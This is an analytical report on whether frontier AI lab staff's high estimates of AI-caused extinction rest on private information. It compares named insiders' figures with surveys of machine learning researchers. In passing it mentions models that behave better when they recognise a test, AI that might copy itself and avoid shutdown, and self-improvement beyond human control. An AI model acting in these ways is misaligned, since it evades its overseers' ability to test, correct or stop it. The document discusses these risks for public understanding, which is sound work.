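# Do the high catastrophe estimates of frontier AI lab staff reflect private information?

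## What does it mean to say that lab staff know something the public does not?

Some of the people who build the most capable AI systems believe those systems could kill everyone, and several have estimated the odds. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10 percent. Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains the Grok models, has given odds as high as 20 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported these figures together in September 2026, after the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had brought them to an audience of millions. People who hear such odds from someone who builds these systems tend to infer that the builder has seen evidence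 that the public has not, which they would not infer if the odds came from a worried philosopher.

The best-known case is from November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, was on the board and told Altman he was fired. The investor Marc Andreessen asked on X what Sutskever had seen, and Elon Musk replied that something must have scared him (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk warns ‘something scared’ OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever*). Reuters had just reported that several OpenAI researchers had warned the board about a new system that could threaten humanity, and the company had acknowledged a project called Q* to its staff. Fortune (2024) later called "What did Ilya see?" a common refrain among people who follow AI.

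Answers under oath came in 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the former board member Helen Toner described a pattern of behaviour concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", a description Altman rejects. So Sutskever did know things that outsiders did not, but he testified about Altman's conduct rather than OpenAI's technology. Q* was also real, and it led to o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI did not release until September 2024. The people asking the question were right that OpenAI had secrets, but the testimony so far suggests they were wrong about which ones motivated Sutskever.

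### The terms

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability. An insider is a current or former leader or technical employee of a frontier lab. Former staff count because they often speak more freely, though their knowledge goes out of date.

These estimates are usually called p(doom), which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* defines as the probability that superintelligent AI (AI that exceeds human intelligence) destroys humanity. Speakers use the term more loosely, so the broader "catastrophe estimate" is a safer name for a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably severe, permanent loss. The event and time limit vary by speaker. Hubinger specified extinction within a decade, while Amodei's phrase includes neither.

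Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. It first asked for the probability, by 2100, of extinction or a collapse without recovery, which it defined as a world economy below $1 trillion a year, or a population below one million, for at least a million years. The worried group, all specialists, ended at a median of 20 percent. The sceptics, most of them forecasters with unusually accurate records, ended at 0.12 percent. When the institute then asked about a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the worried group's median was 40 percent and the sceptics' was 30 percent.

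A catastrophe estimate is also high only relative to other estimates. The most important comparison is with machine learning researchers in general. Broad surveys collect their estimates by sampling people who publish at the main machine learning conferences, whatever their interest in AI risk.

Private information is evidence, available to insiders but not to outsiders, that bears on the risk. Insiders say that it exists. In June 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), which states that AI companies possess "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how adequate their protective measures are and how large the risks are. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, one of the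 signatories, distinguishes trade secrets, which would let another company copy the system, from confidential information, a much larger category that includes internal discussions and facts about safety systems.

Much of what a company hides has no bearing on catastrophe. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, an assessment from the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck Shlegeris judges that none of the publicly known changes to model architecture since GPT-1 matters for understanding whether AI systems will do what their makers want. Outsiders also learn companies' secrets over time. The information lead is how long insiders know something before well-connected outsiders do. Shlegeris is a well-connected outsider who reads everything published, hears the rumours and talks to lab staff all the time. A newspaper reader is missing far more than he is,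 but most of it has already been published.

### What an insider might hold

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to material that outsiders normally never see in that form. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) lists the companies' most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning text, and non-public facts about how the companies use and monitor AI internally and how fast progress is going. The companies could redact any of this from the published version, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public hearing of it. For judging a catastrophe estimate, it makes sense to sort what insiders know into unreleased capabilities, training behaviour, the company's own conduct, and colleagues' private opinions, because each would affect the estimate in a different way.

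Most people who say lab staff have private information are thinking of unreleased capabilities. A lab can finish a model months before anyone outside can use it, and in the meantime its staff know how well the model writes software or breaks into computers. This knowledge bears on a catastrophe estimate mainly through timing. Hubinger considers the risk from present models low but fears superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, with shrinking human involvement. The first signs of that process would appear inside a lab. An early look at a much stronger model could therefore matter a lot for an estimate that covers the next decade.

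Private knowledge of AI progress matters less for an estimate with a distant deadline. Both groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise thought AI would probably surpass humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 88 and 90 percent, yet their estimates of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 150. For both groups, progress in many ordinary capabilities was a weak reason to change their minds, while a finding that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown was among the strongest.

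Developers shape a model by rewarding some outputs and discouraging others, but the model can end up pursuing aims they did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. Lab staff know much more than outsiders about which kinds of misalignment tend to come up and how the company deals with them. Shlegeris ranks this as the most important information that employees have and he lacks. His main example is character training, which forms a model's personality and values, and about which companies have published very little. Many high estimates rest on the claim that nobody can reliably give a very capable system the right aims, so direct experience of trying should be given considerable weight.

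Private information can also lower an employee's estimate, for example if they see simple corrections fix one failure after another. Shlegeris knows some lab employees who moderately changed their views on misalignment risk because of what they learned inside, though he does not say in which direction. Others told him that the proprietary information did not change their views much.

Departing employees talk mostly about plans, safeguards and conduct. Saunders (2024) told the US Senate that he resigned from OpenAI because he had lost faith that the companies would make responsible decisions about artificial general intelligence (AGI) on their own. AGI is a loosely defined term for AI that matches human abilities across the board. Knowledge of this kind affects estimates of how well people will handle the technical problem, but not of how hard that problem is. Someone who thinks alignment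 is quite solvable could still give a high catastrophe estimate after seeing how a company behaves when caution costs it money. The Forecasting Research Institute found that its two groups disagreed, among other things, about how adequately society would respond to dangers from advanced AI, so evidence on that point is relevant to their disagreement. However, an insider sees only one company, and Shlegeris notes that lessons about how an organisation works and whom to trust in it are particularly hard to apply to another.

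Colleagues' private opinions are the hardest item to assess. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes Coxon as writing that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. If he is right, the public estimates understate what some of these people think. But a colleague's opinion is second-hand evidence, worth only as much as the grounds for it, and the listener may not know whether the colleague has studied training logs or is repeating what others think. If ten researchers each became worried because the other nine seemed worried, they have very little evidence among them. People are still strongly tempted to count such opinions. For both groups in the 2023 exercise, a change of mind among their peers would be one of the most informative future events. The institute thinks the more likely reason is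 that people would take the change as a sign of surprising new information.

### Skill and priors

An insider can give a higher estimate than an outsider without having private information, for example because they are better at interpreting public evidence. Someone who has spent years training models may notice things in a published test result that others miss, as a radiologist does with a scan. This skill is hard to tell apart from private information because a lab job provides both. If skill explains the gap, outsiders have a reason to listen to insiders but no reason to suspect that anyone is hiding anything, and an equally experienced university researcher should reach a similar estimate from the same papers.

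The other way is to start from a different prior, the probability a person holds before seeing a given piece of evidence. Two researchers might read the same published finding, that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. One started at a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and the other at 0.1 percent. They agree that the finding is twice as probable if catastrophe is coming as it is if not, which means its likelihood ratio is 2. Both correctly revise their estimates, to about 33 percent and 0.2 percent. Their estimates still differ, although neither has information the other lacks.

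Real disagreements about AI look much like this. The 2023 participants spent eight weeks reading shared material and arguing with one another, after which each group could summarise the other's case well. The worried group's median went from 25 to 20 percent and the sceptics' from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and many of those who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the discussion. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the observation that less intelligent species have often gone extinct when a more intelligent one arrived. The exercise cannot show how typical these starting points are, because each side had only eleven people and the worried ones were recruited largely through the effective altruism community, where concern about AI is common. It does show that a very large gap can remain after a thorough exchange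 of evidence.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) found a similar pattern in public debate. It used language models to analyze the arguments guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast, and found that opposing sides on AI risk rarely disagreed about current facts. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks the dangers are manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, agree about the present state of the technology. They disagree about, for example, how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. However, podcast guests argue from what they can say publicly, so the study could miss disagreements based on confidential facts.

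*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's theorem that rational agents must end with the same estimate if they start from identical priors and have common knowledge of one another's rationality and final estimates. (Common knowledge means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.) Among such agents, if an insider's estimate was 20 percent and an outsider's was 1 percent, the gap would show that the insider had evidence the outsider lacked, and both would have to revise until they agreed. But the paper calls the assumption of identical priors problematic in practice. Without it, an estimate alone cannot show whether the insider has seen private evidence or started from a different prior.

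If lab staff and the public disagree because staff have private information, publishing that information would remove the disagreement. Publishing it would do little about a gap in skill, where explanation or a record of successful predictions would help more, and it might do nothing about a difference in priors.

### The rival explanations

Three further explanations are selection, lab culture and incentives. Worried people may be more likely than their colleagues to seek out these jobs, stay in them or speak up. That would be a selection effect, a difference between groups that comes from who joins, stays or speaks for them and not from what they learned there. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* recalls that people who left OpenAI founded Anthropic because they wanted AI built more safely. Lab culture may also change people's views after they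 arrive, so that 10 percent comes to sound moderate when everyone around them talks in percentages. Incentives may distort what people say in either direction, whatever they believe. Some readers took Hubinger's post for fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, while Hilton and colleagues described confidentiality agreements and a fear of retaliation that keep worried staff quiet. Observers therefore pay attention to costly signals, which are statements or acts that involve a sacrifice people would be unlikely to make without believing what they say, such as giving up pay.

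All of these explanations can apply to one person. A student might join a lab because she already fears AI, see a training run go wrong there, absorb her colleagues' gloom, and then give a journalist a lower estimate than she believes because her employer will read the article. The useful question is how much each explanation contributes to her estimate, and the answer may differ for a colleague.

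The cause of a belief also does not settle whether the belief is true. The student may have been right to be afraid before she applied, based on arguments anyone could read, and an engineer who is afraid because of a secret test result may have misread the result. But the cause does affect how much an outsider should learn from hearing the number. If the 10 percent reflects an unpublished result, it is indirect evidence that the outsider lacked, and she should revise her own estimate. If the speaker already held that view before taking the job, the outsider has learned something about the speaker but has no reason to change an estimate based on the public evidence.

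## What have lab leaders and staff said, and how exact are their numbers?

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, and he accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes his posts. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely think the technology might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. This claim contains no probability, so people who put the odds anywhere from 1 to 50 percent could agree with it.

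Coxon was describing other people's beliefs, and he knew OpenAI much better than Anthropic. According to TechSpot, he joined OpenAI in July 2023, moved to Anthropic in July 2026 and left about two months later. He wrote that many people at OpenAI have not deeply taken in what is at stake, while people at Anthropic understand it well but believe they must get there first because nobody else will act responsibly. By his account, the fear is far from universal at OpenAI.

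Evan Hubinger's reply gave the number, more than 10 percent within a decade. That decade ends in 2036, about six years after the period in Coxon's post. Hubinger's figure is a minimum, so his private estimate could be 11 percent or 60 percent. In the same post he wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

Hubinger's view that present models pose little risk is also Anthropic's official position. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes the company's August assessment, which rated the risk from its models as low, though with less confidence than before, and mentioned early signs of acceleration. Hubinger's 10 percent is therefore a forecast about systems that do not exist yet. A frightening test result from a current model would not be enough to explain it, but private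 knowledge of how fast AI research is speeding up might partly explain it.

Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or similarly bad outcomes, possibly within the next few years. He added that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". The Washington Times (2026) also quotes him as saying that many staff "desperately want to slow down". Marks gave no probability and did not say how many colleagues he had in mind. His remark about seniority is relevant to whether staff concern reflects private information, because senior staff usually see more of what a company knows, but it is one employee's impression.

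Other lab employees joined in, and Zeteo collected statements within 72 hours from nine current or former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Coxon and Hubinger. Ghaffary's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* reports that Anthropic's spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had always been open about AI's "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks". In that statement, the spokesperson neither endorsed nor disputed the 10 percent estimate.

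### Individual estimates

Chief executives have usually been less specific than Hubinger. Dario Amodei gave a range of 10 to 25 percent in 2023 and told Axios 25 percent in 2025. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* seems to combine the two statements, attaching the 2023 range to his 2025 phrase "really, really badly". Since 25 percent was already the top of his range, the later figure does not necessarily mean that he became more worried. Elon Musk put the risk "as high as" 20 percent, which gives an upper limit but not his best estimate.

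Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives and researchers signed it, according to Salon (2023). It contains no probability estimate. Signers presumably think the risk is too large to ignore, but they could think so even if they put it at a fraction of a percent, because the event would kill everyone.

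Safety researchers have been more willing to give figures. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, collects many of them. The site accompanies a book about the danger of superintelligence, and its compilers had little reason to look for low estimates, so the collection cannot show what a typical researcher thinks. But it does preserve the researchers' wording, which headlines drop and which is often very loose. When an interviewer guessed more than 10 and less than 90 percent, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, said he would probably give the same range. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, answered a question about her own death "off the top of my head". Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that the figure was maybe 5 percent, maybe 50 percent, and that he did not think anybody had a good estimate.

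Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, was much firmer. In 2023 he put "AI doom" at 70 percent and considered anyone below about 20 percent very unreasonable. The highest estimate in the collection comes from outside the labs. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, put the figure above 80 percent in 2023, up from about 20 percent two years earlier. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in the field, gave about 20 percent. Evidently, people outside the frontier labs can also arrive at estimates like Amodei's or higher.

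The figures attributed to Geoffrey Hinton, who worked at Google until 2023, vary widely. He said in 2024 that he personally thought the risk was more than 50 percent. Axios attributes to him an estimate of 10 to 20 percent for human extinction. On the BBC's Newsnight, the day after Coxon resigned, he called 10 percent a reasonable estimate. He may have changed his mind, but the figures could also be compatible. He could consider someone else's 10 percent reasonable while holding a higher estimate himself, and he could give a lower number when making allowance for colleagues who disagree with him.

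Paul Christiano led alignment work at OpenAI before he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In 2023 he gave separate probabilities for separate events, each with a condition and a deadline. His statement of September 2026, when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, sounds more alarmed but gives no figure. He wrote that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. In November 2026 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a figure of one in three. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, describes this as the probability of a different event, that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nothing slows AI down.

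Two more estimates come from interviews with current and former lab employees that the nonprofit Palisade Research filmed and published after Coxon's resignation. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the probability of human extinction to a coin toss, according to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put it at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Alex Turner, who resigned from Google DeepMind over its contract with the Pentagon, put his P(doom) at 25 percent in a debate that Shapira published as *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, even though he thinks technical alignment research is going better than expected.

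| Speaker and role at the time | Date | Number | Event | Time limit and condition | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction from badly made AI | Within a year of roughly human-level AI | If Anyone Builds It |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 2023 | None | Human extinction | None | Salon |
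| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 2023 | 10–25% | Things going very badly; wording uncertain | None | NDTV |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | 2023 | 10–90% | p(doom), undefined | None | If Anyone Builds It |
| Paul Christiano, formerly OpenAI | 2023 | 20% | Most humans die | Within 10 years of AI that makes human labour obsolete | If Anyone Builds It |
| Paul Christiano, formerly OpenAI | 2023 | 46% | Humanity irreversibly damages its future | Within 10 years of AI that makes human labour obsolete | If Anyone Builds It |
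| Victoria Krakovna, Google DeepMind | 2023 | About 20% | Her own death from AI | Before 2100 | If Anyone Builds It |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | 2023 | 70% | "AI doom", undefined | None | If Anyone Builds It |
| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly Google | 2024 | Over 50% | "Existential threat" | None | If Anyone Builds It |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | Axios |
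| Elon Musk, xAI | Before September 2026 | Up to 20% | AI destroys humanity | None | Ghaffary |
| Alex Turner, formerly Google DeepMind | 2026 | 25% | p(doom) | None | Shapira |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Hindustan Times |
| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly Google | September 2026 | Calls 10% reasonable | Human extinction | None | Zeteo |
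| Paul Christiano, OpenAI nonprofit board | September 2026 | None | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | "Very near term" | Ghaffary |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 2026 | About 50% | Human extinction | None | Punto Informatico |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | 2026 | At least 10% | Human extinction | None | The Jerusalem Post |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI nonprofit board | November 2026 | 1 in 3 | AI that could overthrow the government exists | Within a year, if nothing slows development | Patel |

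### Which numbers can be compared

The estimates depend heavily on which event is being estimated. Christiano's two figures from 2023 share a condition and a deadline, but the probability more than doubles when the event widens from the death of most humans to irreversible damage to the future. Amodei's 25 percent was for things going "really, really badly", which is probably broader than extinction, so his estimate for extinction alone could be far lower. Hubinger may therefore be more pessimistic than Amodei despite giving a smaller number, since he was estimating a narrower event and gave it only ten years. Krakovna considered a different event, her own death from AI, which would not require everyone else's.

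The probability that AI kills all humans by 2036 cannot be higher than the probability that it ever does. Nanda's minimum of 10 percent has no deadline in the press reports, so it is a weaker claim than Hubinger's, although the two look alike. Hubinger would have to accept Nanda's figure, but Nanda could accept Hubinger's only if he expected most of the danger to come within the next ten years.

Conditional estimates can't be compared directly with unconditional ones. Christiano's 20 percent assumes that somebody has built AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. A reader who accepts that figure, thinks there is an even chance that such AI will ever exist, and ignores dangers from weaker systems would have an unconditional estimate of 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 percent. A reader who is certain that it will exist would estimate 20 percent, even though both agree about how dangerous it is. Legg's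 answer has a similar condition.

Many estimates also contain an unstated assumption about how people will respond. The If Anyone Builds It page that compiles the quotations criticizes p(doom) for this reason. One person may give a high number because they think nobody can prevent the catastrophe, and another because they think people could prevent it but won't. The difference affects what counts as evidence. After more than a thousand lab employees signed a letter about controlling the pace of AI development in July 2026, Kokotajlo revised his published forecasts and became more optimistic that people would choose wisely. He was reacting at least partly to public news about politics.

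Christiano's one in three from November 2026 is the probability that a dangerous capability will exist. It is not a catastrophe estimate, which would also need the probability that the capability leads to catastrophe. He does not treat control as assured, since he thinks no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of working. But multiplying the two figures would not give the probability of catastrophe, because developers could combine approaches or, as he hopes, the AI systems might work out a better one themselves.

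After these adjustments, the estimates for extinction or something close to it still range from about 10 to 50 percent, and Kokotajlo's estimate for "doom," which he does not define, reaches 70 percent. Few of these people claim much precision. Axios notes that inside a lab, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology. So the difference between 10 and 20 percent does not mean much, and a move from one to the other over three years does not show that someone has learned something. The numbers are still exact enough to distinguish these speakers from someone who thinks the risk is one in a thousand.

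### How widely staff share these fears

The people who give numbers in public may not resemble their colleagues. Palisade acknowledges in the FAQ for its interview project, as reported by the Czech technology site SMARTmania, that it found people through its contacts, that those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. It had recorded 22 interviews and published 12. Only one of the 12 people, Jeffrey Ladish, had worked at Anthropic, and he had already left. Palisade also says that it broadly agrees with Coxon. The interviews are good evidence that a researcher such as Irving holds the view he states on camera, but they aren't enough to estimate what share of DeepMind's staff would say the same.

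The letter that prompted Kokotajlo's revision, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026 and reached many more people. The AI blogger thezvi reprinted it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories warned of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter contains no probabilities and does not mention extinction or catastrophe.

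The statement's vagueness helped it attract signatures, because people with very different estimates of the risk could all sign it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the language. Fortune (2026) called the wording "notably careful and slightly vague" and suggested that the signatories might have had the regulatory climate in mind, since the US government had recently restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, complained that the opening line, about a better future that is "not guaranteed", was a mild way to describe experts who disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent.

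akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the public list on the first day. It had 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 were anonymous, and 70 of them left comments. None of the comments gives a probability of catastrophe. Hubinger, Nanda, Leike and Krakovna all signed, and so did Coxon, six weeks before he resigned. But Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed too, and he wrote that he did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thinks good outcomes are the most likely, though he considers the risk of catastrophe high enough to take seriously. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, called the industry's course "insane and suicidal". An anonymous Google employee supported the letter "even if the risk is very low". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* likewise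 found that the signatories disagreed about what they wanted, with one Google researcher warning that a deliberate slowdown could do more harm than good.

Some comments rest on direct experience. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that the models do more of the work every month and that this has significantly sped up the company's progress. An anonymous Anthropic employee described a debate inside the companies over whether AI will be "advancing itself past our control in two years or four". Both remarks concern speed, where insiders' views are most likely to differ from outsiders'. Neither writer gives the odds that loss of control would end in extinction. Anthropic had published research on recursive self-improvement the month before, so the general trend Joseph described was already public, though he may have seen details that were not.

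The signature counts give a rough idea of how support varied between companies. Andrew Trask compared the list on the evening of 28 July with the number of employees on LinkedIn. He counted 546 signatures from Anthropic (9.8 percent of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (3.3 percent), and 199 from Google and Google DeepMind (1.9 percent of the 10,219 people he used as the total). The percentages are approximate because the totals come from LinkedIn profiles, and the list includes recruiters and sales staff as well as researchers. The ordering fits Coxon's description of a company where people understand the stakes and another where many do not. The low percentages are much weaker evidence of how many employees are unworried, because some may not have heard of the letter on its first day, and others may have feared extinction but thought the request too weak.

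The list of signatories is consistent with Marks's remark about seniority. Amodei signed, as did four other co-founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and the chief scientist of Meta's AI work, so senior people signed at a much higher rate than 4 percent. But thezvi thinks the organisers concentrated on prominent people, which would produce the same pattern even if junior staff were just as worried. Signing was also easy for senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the most signatures, because both endorsed the letter. Their signatures are less informative than Hubinger's post, because he volunteered a number that his employer had not.

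Some experienced people in or near the labs find the fears unconvincing. One is Yann LeCun, who was until recently Meta's chief AI scientist, and few people can have had better access to what a large AI company was building. Another is Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher at SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. In Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, he said the arguments "don't really hold water" and compared them to science fiction. Coxon himself, asked how AI would end humanity, wrote that specific scenarios are very difficult to convey. He could still be right, since a person can expect to lose to a much stronger chess player without knowing which moves will do it, but outsiders are being asked to give weight to his judgement without being able to inspect much of his reasoning.

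## How far do these numbers lie above those of academic machine learning researchers?

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, put almost the same questions to machine learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its surveys are the best available measure of how worried the field is as a whole. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds. For 2023, the team looked up everyone who had published the year before at any of six leading venues, including NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. They reached 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work, and received 2,778 responses (15 percent). The 2022 round went to a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML alone, and drew 738 responses (17 percent).

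The survey team invited people because they had published, whoever employed them, so "academic" only roughly describes this group. It includes authors at companies, a few of them at frontier labs. Participants who agreed to be named include Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Yoshua Bengio, and Dan Hendrycks. However, an engineer who trains models but publishes nothing could not be invited.

### What the surveys asked

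All respondents answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They assumed that it would exist one day and divided 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). Each person later received one of three questions, chosen at random, that were more direct. The exact wordings are in the preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), which has the same title as the journal article.

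| Event | Median 2022 | Mean 2022 | Median 2023 | Mean 2023 | Answers in 2023 | Gave 10% or more in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 5% | 14% | 5% | 9% | 2,704 | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 | 47% |
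| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% | 661 | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within the next 100 years | Not asked | Not asked | 5% | 14.4% | 655 | 41% |

The third row should not be higher than the second. If people lose control of advanced AI and go extinct as a result, AI advances have caused human extinction, so the narrower event cannot be more probable than the wider one. No respondent contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version, but the groups were random samples of the same population. The median doubled, apparently because mentioning loss of control made the outcome easier to imagine. Hubinger's 10 percent is also twice the median of 5 percent, so a gap of that size could come from wording alone.

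The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. On the question in the second row, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. The median was 5 percent, so the lower quartile was between 0 and 5 percent and the upper quartile was between 19 and 24 percent. At least a quarter of these researchers therefore put the chance of extinction or something comparable at 19 percent or more, when few of them were discussing it in public.

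AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Across 1,489 answers, the median was now 10 percent and the mean 18 percent. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania gives the quartiles for December 2024 as 1, 10 and 25 percent and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

The mean rose by less than two points in fourteen months, so the doubling of the median doesn't show that ordinary researchers became twice as worried. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, and in 2023 47 percent of respondents had already given 10 percent or more. If a few more in every hundred moved from 5 to 10, the median would double. The typical researcher's estimate is better described as between 5 and 10 percent in both years.

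Other surveys that Grace and colleagues review point to somewhat lower figures. A 2019 survey of researchers who had published at the same two conferences found a median of 2 percent for an extremely bad outcome. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, gave 0.38 percent. In a 2022 survey of computational linguists, 36 percent agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

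### How much weight the baseline can bear

Of the people invited to take the AI Impacts survey, 85 percent did not answer. If worried researchers answered more often than unworried ones, the real baseline would be lower and the insiders would stand out more. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives evidence against this. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction. The median also stays at 5 percent among people who had previously given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and who seem unlikely to have taken the survey out of concern about it.

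Some researchers refuse such surveys because they think the subject is silly. AI Impacts mentions a very small informal poll in which this might account for about 10 percent of non-respondents, though it doubts the share is that large. Suppose it is, that all of these people would have answered zero, and that the other non-respondents resemble the respondents. The true median would then be at about the 45th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received, which it reports is still 5 percent. The true median could be far lower only if non-respondents held quite different opinions for reasons nobody has measured.

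A more serious problem is that an answer of 5 percent may not reflect a firm estimate. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of AI risk nearly six orders of magnitude apart, depending on how the question was put. The graduates gave lower estimates when they saw examples of very unlikely events and their odds. AI Impacts doubts that the same prompt would lower machine learning researchers' estimates as much, because researchers are more used to numbers and those who had thought more about the risk tended to give higher answers. But no one has tested this on them or on frontier lab staff.

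### The size of the gap

Of the two best-known estimates from Anthropic, Dario Amodei's 25 percent is easier to compare with the surveys, because it has no deadline and his phrase "really, really badly" resembles the surveys' phrase "extremely bad". It is five times the 2023 median for future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment, but only about one and a half times the mean. It is two and a half times the median in the December 2024 round.

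These ratios still make Amodei look more unusual than he is. In the 2023 survey, one in ten respondents gave at least 25 percent to an extremely bad outcome, and by December 2024 a quarter gave 25 percent or more to extinction or severe disempowerment. He would have been among the more pessimistic people at a machine learning conference, but his estimate would not have seemed strange there. Rank is more useful than a ratio to the median or mean for judging whether someone's opinion is unusual.

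Evan Hubinger's figure is less ordinary than it looks. His minimum of 10 percent equals the December 2024 median and is well below either mean, but his deadline is ten years, while the shortest period in the AI Impacts questions is 100 years. The surveys counted disempowerment as well as extinction.

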